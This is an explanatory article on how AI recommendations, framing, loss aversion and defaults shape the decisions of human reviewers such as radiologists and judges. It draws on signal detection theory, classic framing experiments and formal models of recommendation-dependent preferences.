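# How AI suggestions, framing and loss aversion change the decisions of human reviewers

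## What do framing, loss aversion and a default mean for someone reviewing a case?

In AI-assisted review, a person sees an algorithm's prediction or recommendation about a case and then makes the final decision. Radiologists read scans this way, and federal pretrial officers in the United States look at a risk assessment of the defendant before they set bail. The person and the algorithm together often do no better than one of them alone, even though each may have information the other lacks. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Part of the reason may be how reviewers respond to the advice. Psychology and economics have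 terms for the pressures on reviewers, and the example of a single scan can introduce most of them.

The scan comes from *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021), a reading study of breast tomosynthesis (a layered X-ray of the breast). It shows a 15-millimetre invasive cancer, which appeared as a distortion in the tissue pattern. Of 18 radiologists reading it unaided, 8 would have recalled the woman for further tests. When an AI system marked the spot and scored the exam 10 out of 10, its highest category of cancer likelihood, 15 of the 18 would have recalled her.

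The AI was right, and the woman would have been better off. But the increase from 8 to 15 doesn't show what the radiologists were thinking. Some may have looked again at the marked spot and seen the distortion. Others may have seen nothing new and recalled her anyway, because sending home a woman with a score of 10 is hard to defend if she turns out to have cancer.

Wording could also have played a part. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently. A display might read "8% chance of cancer", which is a loss frame because it emphasises what the patient could lose, or "92% chance of no cancer", which is a gain frame. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, repeat a classic example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a 90% chance of surviving the month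 after surgery reassures people more than a 10% chance of dying in it.

A *reference point* is the outcome or action against which a person counts gains and losses. *Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of equal size. A radiologist who starts out expecting to send a woman home will count needlessly recalling her for more tests as a loss. If the radiologist starts out expecting to recall her, the loss to fear is a missed cancer.

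A *default* is the option that takes effect if the reviewer does nothing, or the one they can choose without having to justify it. In Swedish breast screening, a woman gets what radiologists there call a "healthy letter" unless they decide to recall her. An AI flag can reverse the default without any change in the rules, because not recalling her becomes the decision that needs a reason. Researchers would count that decision as an *override*, meaning one that departs from the AI's suggestion. The score of 10 was *descriptive* advice, which reports a risk without recommending an action. *Prescriptive* advice would have named the action ("recall"). In practice, a radiologist may well read a high score as an instruction.

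Defaults are closely related to *omission bias*, which Awanzo and Thompson define as judging harm from one's own action to be worse than the same harm from doing nothing. In their example, a doctor hesitates to give a clot-dissolving drug after a mild stroke because they give more weight to a bleed caused by the drug than to damage from the untreated stroke.

*Anchoring* is the habit of relying too heavily on an early piece of information, as when a clinician mistakes a torn aorta for a heart attack and keeps that diagnosis despite later findings. An anchor distorts the reviewer's estimate of how likely the disease is, whereas a default can change the decision without changing that estimate.

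*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, in a way that can be measured. In its model, a radiologist's final belief is a weighted sum of the evidence in the AI's prediction and the evidence in the radiologist's own reading. Automation bias means giving the AI too much weight relative to the radiologist's own evidence, and automation neglect means giving it too little. In the paper's experiment with 227 radiologists, the best-fitting weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own evidence, which is automation neglect. Researchers therefore can't assume that reviewers will show automation bias. *Over-adherence* is a broader term for following a suggestion more often than the information in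 it justifies, whatever the cause.

### The decision threshold

Reviewers often lean towards one action for a perfectly good reason: the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. A *false alarm* recalls a healthy woman for tests she did not need. A *miss* sends a woman home with cancer. Write c_I for the cost of a false alarm, c_II for the cost of a miss and p for the probability of cancer. Recalling her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I, and sending her home has an expected cost of p × c_II. The two are equal at

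p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

and above p*, the *decision threshold*, recall is the better choice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use this rule for any choice between a safe and a risky action, including a judge's choice between jail and release. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Medicine has had its own version of this formula for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, restated in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. It equals 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. A miss forgoes B and a false alarm causes H, so the two formulas are the same. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for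 the decision-maker's values. In their equation, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease has twice the threshold of one who minds them equally.

Thresholds therefore vary a lot between conditions. Clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, 2023). Radiologists also differ from one another. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) used pneumonia diagnoses on 5.5 million chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system to infer how much weight radiologists gave to missed and unnecessary diagnoses. The average radiologist treated a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio was 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists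 and 7.91 at the 90th, which by the rule above gives thresholds of about 15% and 11%.

None of this requires loss aversion or any other bias, and it also differs from disliking risk. Suppose one screening programme misses exactly 10 cancers every year, and another has an even chance of missing none or 20. Both miss 10 on average, but someone who dislikes risk prefers the first because its results vary less, however the choice is worded. In a single case, disliking risk often favours recall, since more imaging narrows the range of outcomes, but it can favour holding back when the active step is itself risky, such as major surgery.

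The effect of loss aversion depends on the reviewer's reference point. Suppose a missed cancer is still nine times as bad as a needless recall, and the radiologist counts losses double. If the starting point is "she is going home", a needless recall is a loss and counts twice, while catching a cancer is a gain, so the threshold for recall rises from 10% to 2/(2 + 9), or 18%. If the starting point is "she is coming back for tests", the missed cancer counts twice and the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%. The same radiologist would therefore send a woman with a 10% risk home in the first case and recall her in the second. Loss aversion favours the decision the reviewer starts from, and doesn't by itself make the reviewer more careful. In McLaughlin and Spiess's formal model, that starting point is the AI's recommendation.

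Researchers can test whether a reviewer's threshold is reasoned by changing how a case is presented. A radiologist who has good reasons to treat a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm should keep to that ratio when the display changes from "8% cancer" to "92% no cancer", or when "recall" becomes the suggested action, unless the suggestion carries new information. If the wording alone changes the radiologist's threshold for recall, something other than a reasoned view is affecting it. The distinction matters for *debiasing*, meaning any change to the display, the procedure or the reviewer's preparation meant to reduce a bias. Better wording might remove a framing effect, but it should not change a considered nine-to-one judgement. Nor will it help much when a hospital punishes doctors for overriding the AI, because doctors who give way are then responding to a real penalty.

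### When the cautious choice is not the default

The *cautious choice* is the one that guards against the worse error. A radiologist makes it by recalling the patient, and a judge who most fears a new crime makes it by detaining the defendant. When the AI flags a scan, following its suggestion to recall the patient is both the default and the cautious choice.

When the AI marks a woman's scan as "normal", sending her home becomes the default, but recalling her is still the cautious choice. A radiologist who sees something faintly odd on the scan must therefore override the AI to be cautious. Similarly, a low-risk score makes release the default for a defendant whom a nervous judge would rather detain.

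So relying on the AI can lead a reviewer to recall more of the scans it flags and fewer of the scans it clears. The net effect depends on how many scans are in each group and how the reviewer would have judged them alone. If an AI flags 60 scans in 1,000 and clears the other 940, even a small effect on each cleared scan could outweigh a large effect on each flagged one. The overall recall rate could also stay the same despite large changes in both groups, because the changes could cancel out. Any claim that AI makes reviewers more cautious therefore has to specify what the AI recommended.

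### Better judgement or a moved threshold

Suppose a clinic brings in an AI, and its radiologists then recall more patients and find more cancers. They may have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or they may just be recalling patients more readily, which they could have done without the AI.

Signal detection theory separates the two. Each scan gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. Diseased scans tend to give more of it than healthy ones, but the two bell curves overlap, so the reader has to pick a level of evidence, the criterion, above which to answer "yes". As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) explains, this level is flexible, and observers can adjust it to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. The distance between the curves measures the ability to discriminate, d′. The position of the criterion is c. The standard formulas,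 here as in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025), are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The hit rate is what doctors call sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader catches. The false alarm rate is 1 minus specificity, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears.

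Psychologists call a positive c "conservative" because the observer is reluctant to give the positive answer. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) uses the term this way in a study of face matching. But in cancer screening, a radiologist who is reluctant to answer "yes" is less cautious, so more caution means a lower c.

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 cases, 100 of them with disease. After the clinic introduces AI, sensitivity rises from 80% to 88% and specificity falls from 90% to 83%.

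| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases found | 80 | 88 |
| Misses | 20 | 12 |
| False alarms | 90 | 153 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| c | +0.22 | −0.11 |

Without AI, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of +0.22. With AI, the two z values are 1.17 and −0.95, so d′ hardly changes but c falls to −0.11. The readers discriminate about as well as before, but they now recall patients on weaker evidence. A supporter of the AI could truthfully say that it helped find eight more patients, and a critic could reply that the share of correct decisions dropped from 89.0% to 83.5%. Neither figure shows whether the readers became better at reading scans.

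The clinic avoided 8 misses and added 63 false alarms, so the change was worth making only if one miss is worse than about 7.9 false alarms (63/8). At the average weight that Chan and colleagues estimated for pneumonia, 6.71, the change would have done more harm than good. For a radiologist at their 90th percentile, with a weight of 7.91, the harm and benefit would have been about equal. Under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the clinic's readers at first recalled patients with at least a 15% probability of disease, and later those with at least 8%. They would have made the same shift if they had gone from treating a miss as 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm to treating it as 11.4 times as bad.

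Real improvement shows up as a higher d′, which measures how well reviewers tell cases apart. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) reports that junior residents in Singapore went from 56.9% to 61.6% sensitivity with AI, while their specificity rose from 94.6% to 96.3%. By the same formulas, their average d′ rose from 1.78 to 2.08, while c, their threshold for flagging a case, stayed near 0.7.

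If the two curves differ in width, d′ can change even when only the criterion has moved. Researchers who collect graded answers can avoid this problem by using the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises discrimination across all possible criteria. Carragher and Hancock calculate it using a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". A change in criterion is also not always a mistake, since readers who recalled too few patients before may now be closer to the right number.

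A reviewer's skill can also affect their threshold. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often should have missed fewer. Their explanation is that a less skilled radiologist who dreads missing a case has good reason to diagnose more readily, to compensate for reading the evidence less accurately. An AI that makes a reviewer's reading more or less accurate could shift the threshold for the same reason, even without loss aversion.

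### What a study needs in order to detect the shift

A study of how AI recommendations change reviewers' decisions needs an arm without AI. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe each reviewer as having several potential decisions on a case: one if the AI recommends action, another if it recommends against action, and a third, the "active decision", if it recommends nothing. Comparing flagged scans with cleared ones cannot show which recommendation changed the decision. A radiologist who recalls a patient when the AI flags the scan, and sends the patient home when the AI clears it, might have done either without the AI.

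Ideally the same person reads each case with and without AI, but they may remember the first reading when they do the second. Agarwal and colleagues had one group of radiologists read each of 60 patients' cases four times, once for each combination of with or without AI and with or without the clinical history, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session, which suggests that the gap was long enough to prevent memory of the prediction from influencing them. Another group read every case first without AI and then with it. They could not have remembered the AI's answer during the unaided reading, but any change in their estimates could have come from the AI or from looking at the case a second time.

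The cases must also include both healthy scans that the AI flags and cancers that it clears. If its only errors are flagged healthy scans, readers who follow it too closely will recall too many patients and look cautious. Including cancers that the AI clears helps distinguish the two explanations, because over-adherent readers will miss more of them, whereas readers with a lower threshold for recall will catch more. How often each error occurs depends on the tool's settings. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026) compared two settings of a chest X-ray aid, with six radiologists and 375 patients. For lung opacities, readers had higher specificity with the version tuned for specificity, while their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two. Results from one setting may therefore not apply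 to another.

The proportion of cancers in a test set may also affect readers' decisions. Researchers often include many cancers because real screening finds so few. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. Radiologists had recalled 31% of these women in the original screening, but the study readers, also without AI, recalled 57%. Sensitivity rose from 61% to 81% and specificity fell from 98% to 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and became readier to recall women without meaning to. This is plausible, since c fell from about +0.9 to −0.2. But d′ also fell, from 2.4 to 1.3, and the study readers lacked the biopsy histories and reported symptoms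 that the original readers had, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two readings.

The value of a given shift also depends on the disease rate. In the invented clinic, when one patient in ten is diseased, the same change in sensitivity and specificity is worthwhile only if a miss is at least as bad as 7.9 false alarms. If half the patients are diseased, as in the Swedish test set, the figure falls to 0.9, and almost anybody would approve the change. If one in a hundred is diseased, it rises to 87.

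## How far does the wording of evidence change expert judgement when no AI is involved?

Researchers usually study framing with short written problems. They word the same problem in two ways, randomly assign each participant to read one version, and compare the two groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups has to come from the wording.

Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, uses a standard division of framing problems into three kinds. In *risky-choice framing*, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, both described as gains or both as losses. In *attribute framing*, people rate something after one of its features is described, such as an operation's "70% success rate" or "30% failure rate". *Goal framing* emphasises either the benefit of taking an action or the harm of not taking it. A screen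 that reads "8% chance of cancer" or "92% chance of no cancer" is attribute framing. A reminder that prompt recall saves lives, or that delayed recall leads to deaths, is goal framing.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia a now-famous choice between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72% of them. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose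 the first programme. The programmes were the same in both versions, so the change in wording lowered the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman also saw the reversal in university faculty and physicians, but gave no separate figures for them. Zukier (2017) reports in *Flipping Patients and Frames* that public-health professionals were just as susceptible.

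Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with *prospect theory*, their account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In this theory, each further gain from the reference point matters less than the one before. Going from 0 to 200 lives saved therefore feels like a bigger step than going from 400 to 600. The same holds for losses, except that the curve is steeper there, and this extra steepness is loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, give the version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992:

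v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

On this curve, saving 200 people is worth 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 278, or 93. The sure option wins. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −439, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −418, so now the gamble wins. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves alone.)

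The 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, usually written λ (lambda), and it doesn't affect the result because it multiplies both losses equally. Without it, the gamble would still be the smaller loss, at 186 against 195. The reversal comes from the bend in the curve, so people with no loss aversion could still show a strong framing effect.

### The lung cancer study

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), working with Tversky, ran the classic medical experiment. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, they asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many patients out of 100 would live:

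| | Alive after treatment | Alive at one year | Alive at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Others read the matching numbers of deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive with the survival wording. Four years later, Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of 217 people chose radiation with the survival wording, compared with 44% of 336 with the mortality wording. They added that the effect was no smaller in experienced physicians than in patients.

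Separate percentages for the physicians are harder to find. *Puzzle*, a short item on statistics.com, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read of 90% survival in the first month, and 50% when they read of 10% mortality. It doesn't name the study behind these figures, so they are less reliable than the totals. The totals also vary between accounts. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% and 58% chose surgery under the two wordings, a gap of 17 percentage points, while Tversky and Kahneman's figures imply a gap of 26.

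Gain wording favoured the safe option in the disease problem, but here it favours surgery, which carries the immediate risk of death. The same value curve can produce both results. In survival wording, surgery's ten early deaths are a drop from 100 survivors to 90, where the gain curve is fairly flat, while in mortality wording they are a rise from 0 deaths to 10, where the loss curve is steepest. With the exponent of 0.88 and no loss aversion, switching from survival to mortality wording raises the weight of those deaths from 5.1 to 7.6 and lowers the weight of surgery's advantage at five years, 12 extra survivors, from 7.1 to 6.3.

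Macchi and Zulato offer a simpler explanation, that people misread the numbers. They repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, a third of them studying medicine, and found an even larger effect. With survival wording, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% with mortality wording. The medical students showed the effect too. But several students complained that the figures added up to 108 deaths among 100 patients. They had added the 10, 32 and 66 deaths together, although each figure already included the earlier deaths.

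Macchi and Zulato then showed another 180 students either the old format or a new one, in which "22 more" patients would have died by one year and "34 more" by five. With the old format, 64.4% chose surgery in survival wording and 22.2% in mortality wording. With the new format, 73.3% and 71.1% did, and the framing effect disappeared. A third experiment tested only mortality wording, with 430 people. About half of those who read the old format thought the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who read the new one.

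This seriously weakens the most cited evidence on framing in medicine but may not refute it. An earlier study that Macchi and Zulato discuss still found an effect when it gave the deaths separately for each period, although another study that also did so found none.

### How large the effects are

*Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) compared several kinds of framing by giving 500 male undergraduates one medical problem each. The students were in ten groups, two for each problem, and answered on a six-point scale. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. When d is 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

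| Problem | The two wordings | What the wording did | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a drug (attribute) | 70 of 100 patients improved, or 30 did not | Raised the average rating from 3.26 to 4.36 when positive | 0.64 |
| Giving up bacon (goal) | Stopping lowers the risk of heart disease, or continuing raises it | Made students readier to stop when it stressed the harm | 0.40 |
| Rescuing 600 critically ill patients (risky choice) | Patients saved, or patients who die | Favoured the gamble when it described deaths | 0.52 |
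| Surgery or radiation for a relative (risky choice) | Patients who live, or patients who die | Favoured surgery when it described survival | 0.42 |
| Choosing an eye surgeon (number size) | Which complication appears as a small number | Reversed the preferred surgeon | 1.21 |

The largest effect came when students compared two eye surgeons who had each treated 200 patients. Surgeon A had 3 cases of keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, and 9 of worsened sight, while surgeon B had 10 and 2. Students preferred A when they read how many patients had keratitis (3 and 10) and how many did not have worsened sight (191 and 198). They leaned towards B when they read how many had worsened sight (9 and 2) and how many did not have keratitis (197 and 190). A gap between 3 and 10 is easier to notice than one between 197 and 190. A clinical display that counts harmed patients for one risk and unharmed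 patients for another could mislead in the same way.

The surgery problem is also relevant to Macchi and Zulato's explanation. In its mortality version, 50 of 100 patients die because of the operation and 10 of the 50 survivors die within five years. There is no running total to misread, but the wording still had an effect. Peng and colleagues used only one problem for each kind of framing, and their subjects were students, so the ranking of the five kinds is tentative.

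Pooled results give effects of about the same size. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgement, with 49,564 participants, and found a d of 0.50 when different people read the two versions, along with some evidence of publication bias. Tversky and Kahneman's original percentages work out at a d of about 1.2, so the first result was unusually large. Kühberger concludes that the effect on risky choices in general varies in size with the design of the experiment but doesn't disappear. The evidence for goal framing is much weaker. The meta-analyses he cites found very small effects, mostly not significant, which makes the bacon result look like an exception. Attribute framing, the kind closest to a risk score on a screen, seems robust in individual studies, but Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis of it.

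There is less evidence from clinical work, and the results are less dramatic. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* asked doctors and families in intensive care to predict which patients would live. Senior physicians had an AUC of 0.85 when the question was about surviving and 0.79 when it was about dying. Residents scored 0.80 and 0.82. Family members scored 0.69 and 0.56, and the second score was not reliably better than guessing. The doctors could therefore rank patients by risk under either wording. But AUC measures only ranking, so it would not have changed if the word "die" had made every doctor more pessimistic by the same amount, even though a fixed threshold for treatment would then have given different decisions.

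Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians decided on adjuvant therapy, the treatment that follows surgery to stop the cancer returning. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when doctors described outcomes negatively, but found no significant link. The doctors tended to describe outcomes in much the same way, so there was little variation to compare. Interviews suggest that framing does occur in practice. Awanzo and Thompson cite a study of experienced doctors who decide on blood transfusions before a patient reaches hospital. Examples of framing appeared in 5 of 10 interviews, though interviews can't show how often it changed a decision.

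Doctors also respond strongly to whether a reduction in risk is given in relative or absolute terms. A drug that cuts deaths from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 reduces the risk by a third, or by 1 in 1,000. *What do we know about communicating risk?* cites several studies in which relative figures influenced professionals much more than absolute ones. It also reports that patients with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when they read the relative reduction, while 23% refused when they read the absolute reduction and 56% when they read their personal probability of benefit. The relative figure leaves out how high the risk was to begin with, so the effect is not purely one of framing.

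### Does the wording carry information of its own?

The same objection may apply to gain and loss frames. In Kühberger's example, a thirsty person might call a glass of beer half empty and a satisfied person might call it half full, so a listener can infer the speaker's view from the wording. Similarly, a surgeon who says "10% of patients die" may be hinting that this rate is high for the operation. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie, whose 2006 work Macchi and Zulato draw on, call this *information leakage*. If they are right, a doctor who reacts to a colleague's choice of words may be reasoning well.

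The leakage argument is weaker when nobody chose the wording for the particular case. If software prints "chance of cancer" for every patient, the phrase gives no hint about any one of them. Wording that an experimenter assigns at random gives no hint either, but participants may not know it was random and may read it as they would a message from a colleague. Leakage is therefore hard to rule out in the classic experiments.

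Hints from the experimenter can't explain every inconsistency, though. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is $10 better whether the person wins or loses, so no hint could make the other one sensible. When 86 people saw the two pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one. This experiment split up a decision rather than rewording it, but a reviewer who sees cases one at a time may be open to the same mistake.

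Query theory holds that people decide by asking themselves for reasons one after another, and that a frame affects which reasons they look for first. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025), changing the order in which people looked for reasons cut the framing effect from a d of 0.92 to 0.39. Leaked information is probably not the whole explanation, because the order of people's thoughts should then hardly matter, but it could account for some of the remaining effect.

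Another objection is that readers may not take the two versions of the disease problem as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and in ordinary speech people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. If at least 200 people will be saved, the sure option is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average, but if at least 400 will die, it is worse than the gamble. Someone who read the two versions this way would be right to switch from the sure option to the gamble.

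Tversky and Kahneman told their students to treat the estimates as exact, which counts against this reading, although some students may not have treated every number that way. People could also have read the surgery figures in the lung cancer problem as minimums. "At least 90 live" makes surgery sound better than "at least 10 die", while radiation's "all live" and "none die" can only be read one way. Giving both figures removes the ambiguity. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures were more willing to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures, and so were people who saw only survival figures. The mortality wording alone therefore seems to have put people off surgery, though the result doesn't show whether they misread the number or reacted to the word "die". A single patient's "8% chance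 of cancer" is much harder to read as "at least 8%".

### How strong is loss aversion?

Researchers need gambles that mix a gain with a loss to measure loss aversion (λ), because λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss. Someone who is only just willing to toss a coin to win $100 or lose $50 has a λ of 2, if value rises in proportion to money.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest estimate, based on 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.955, with a 95% interval of 1.820 to 2.102. The older figure of 2.25, which many economists still use, came from 25 graduate students answering questions about hypothetical lotteries.

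Other meta-analyses give lower values. One on choices between consumer brands estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and one that reanalysed raw data from 19 sets of gambling experiments estimated 1.31. These meta-analyses cover different kinds of decision, and researchers also define λ in different ways. Brown and colleagues point out that if the gain and loss curves have different exponents, λ depends on the unit of money. For example, someone with exponents of 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses might weigh a $1 loss twice as heavily as a $1 gain. That person would weigh a $100 loss only 1.26 times as heavily as a $100 gain, and a one-cent loss 3.2 times as heavily as a one-cent gain.

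Estimates of loss aversion (λ) also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a common method, people accept or reject a list of coin tosses with a fixed gain and steadily rising losses. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) shows how this can exaggerate λ. When the gain is $100 and the possible losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100, a person answering at random would get an average λ of 3.47, because most of the losses are smaller than the gain.

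Zeif and Yechiam replied to Mrkva and colleagues (2020), who had used such lists with a very large sample and found loss aversion even for losses of 2 to 7 euros. Zeif and Yechiam reproduced that result with the original lists. They then ran five studies with 2,001 people, spreading the losses evenly above and below the gain and presenting them in random order. Loss aversion disappeared for small sums. It was slight at around $40 (mean λ of 1.16) and clear at $100 (λ of 1.54). In one of these studies, about half the participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6.

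Attachment to a default may also explain part of the effect, because a person who rejects a coin toss keeps what they have. When Zeif and Yechiam replaced "accept or reject" with a choice between the toss and "get 0", λ fell from 1.00 to 0.84. Some earlier experiments have found people giving more weight to gains. Loss aversion therefore appears real for large stakes but doubtful for small ones, at least with money.

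A λ measured with coin tosses may not apply to clinical decisions, where the stakes are large but the main loss falls on the patient. For the radiologist who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless recall, a λ of 1.955 gives a recall threshold of about 18% if she starts from sending the woman home and 5% if she starts from recalling her. With a λ of 1.31, the thresholds are closer together, at 13% and 8%.

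### Omission bias and defensive medicine

In one article on omission bias that Awanzo and Thompson reviewed, the doctors of a 15-year-old boy thought, looking back, that they had worried too much about bleeding from an anticoagulant and too little about a clot growing and reaching his lungs. Another article describes doctors who withhold fluids and accept failing kidneys because fluids could cause dangerous pressure in the abdomen.

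These cases are plausible but weak evidence of bias, since the treatment may have been the greater danger. A proper test would keep the harms and their probabilities equal and change only whether the harm came from acting or waiting. Awanzo and Thompson found just 16 articles on cognitive biases in critical care, and three dealt with omission bias.

*Defensive medicine* means choosing tests or treatments mainly to avoid blame or a lawsuit. One of those three articles describes how fear of regret, blame or legal consequences affects clinical decisions. This fear may stop a doctor from giving a risky drug, but it may also lead a radiologist to recall a woman for tests she probably doesn't need. Omission bias would make the radiologist less likely to recall her, because recall is the active step.

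In Chan and colleagues' study, radiologists gave missed pneumonias far more weight than unnecessary diagnoses, so any reluctance to act did not outweigh their concern about missing a case. We can't tell from this weighting whether they were thinking of the patient or of a complaint, because a missed pneumonia can have serious consequences for both the patient and the radiologist.

Clinicians may also find it hard to learn from experience how to weigh the two errors. Awanzo and Thompson describe policies that limit treatment for babies born at 24 weeks. Few of these babies survive, partly because of the limits, and the low survival rate seems to justify the policies. Doctors who predict a poor outcome after a cardiac arrest also seldom get unbiased feedback. If they withdraw treatment and the patient dies, they can't find out whether the patient would have lived.

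## Why might an AI recommendation become the reviewer's default?

People often keep an option that someone else has preselected for them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out choice, where the option stands unless the person declines it, with an opt-in choice, where the person has to ask for it. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely, with a clear increase in 46 of the 58 comparisons, no clear effect in 10 and a decrease in 2.

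*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the same researchers, describes three ways defaults can work. People may take the default as advice from whoever set it. Keeping it is easier than switching. Once people regard an option as theirs, they don't like giving it up. In the pooled data, defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like something the person already had.

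An AI recommendation is a looser kind of default when the reviewer has to enter a decision either way, but the reasons people stick with defaults could still apply. A radiologist may follow the AI because it is often right, because checking it takes work, or because being wrong after overruling it feels worse than being wrong after following it. McLaughlin and Spiess built their model around the last of these reasons.

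### How the model works

In the model's terms, recalling a woman for tests is the safe action and sending her home is the risky one. The outcome is "bad" if she has cancer and "good" if she doesn't.

The reviewer and the AI each have information that the other lacks. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main example, a judge hears how a defendant answers questions in court, while an algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants. Both have the defendant's sentencing history. The algorithm's designer chooses a rule that turns the algorithm's private information into a recommendation, either "safe" (jail) or "risky" (release). The judge sees the recommendation but not the private information behind it, combines the recommendation with their own information, and decides.

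The designer and the reviewer agree on the losses from a false alarm (c_I) and a miss (c_II). The model adds two losses that only the reviewer feels. Δ_II is the extra loss when the reviewer takes the risky action against a "safe" recommendation and the outcome is bad. Δ_I is the extra loss when the reviewer takes the safe action against a "risky" recommendation and the outcome is good. The reviewer feels no extra loss when an override turns out to be right.

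Without these losses, the decision threshold is c_I / (c_I + c_II) whatever the AI recommends. With them, the reviewer has two thresholds:

after "safe": c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

after "risky": (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

A "safe" recommendation raises the reviewer's estimate of the probability of a bad outcome, which is useful if the AI has information the reviewer lacks. It also lowers the threshold probability above which the reviewer chooses the safe option, for reasons unrelated to the patient. A "risky" recommendation lowers the estimate and raises the threshold. In both cases, the change in threshold makes the reviewer follow the recommendation too often.

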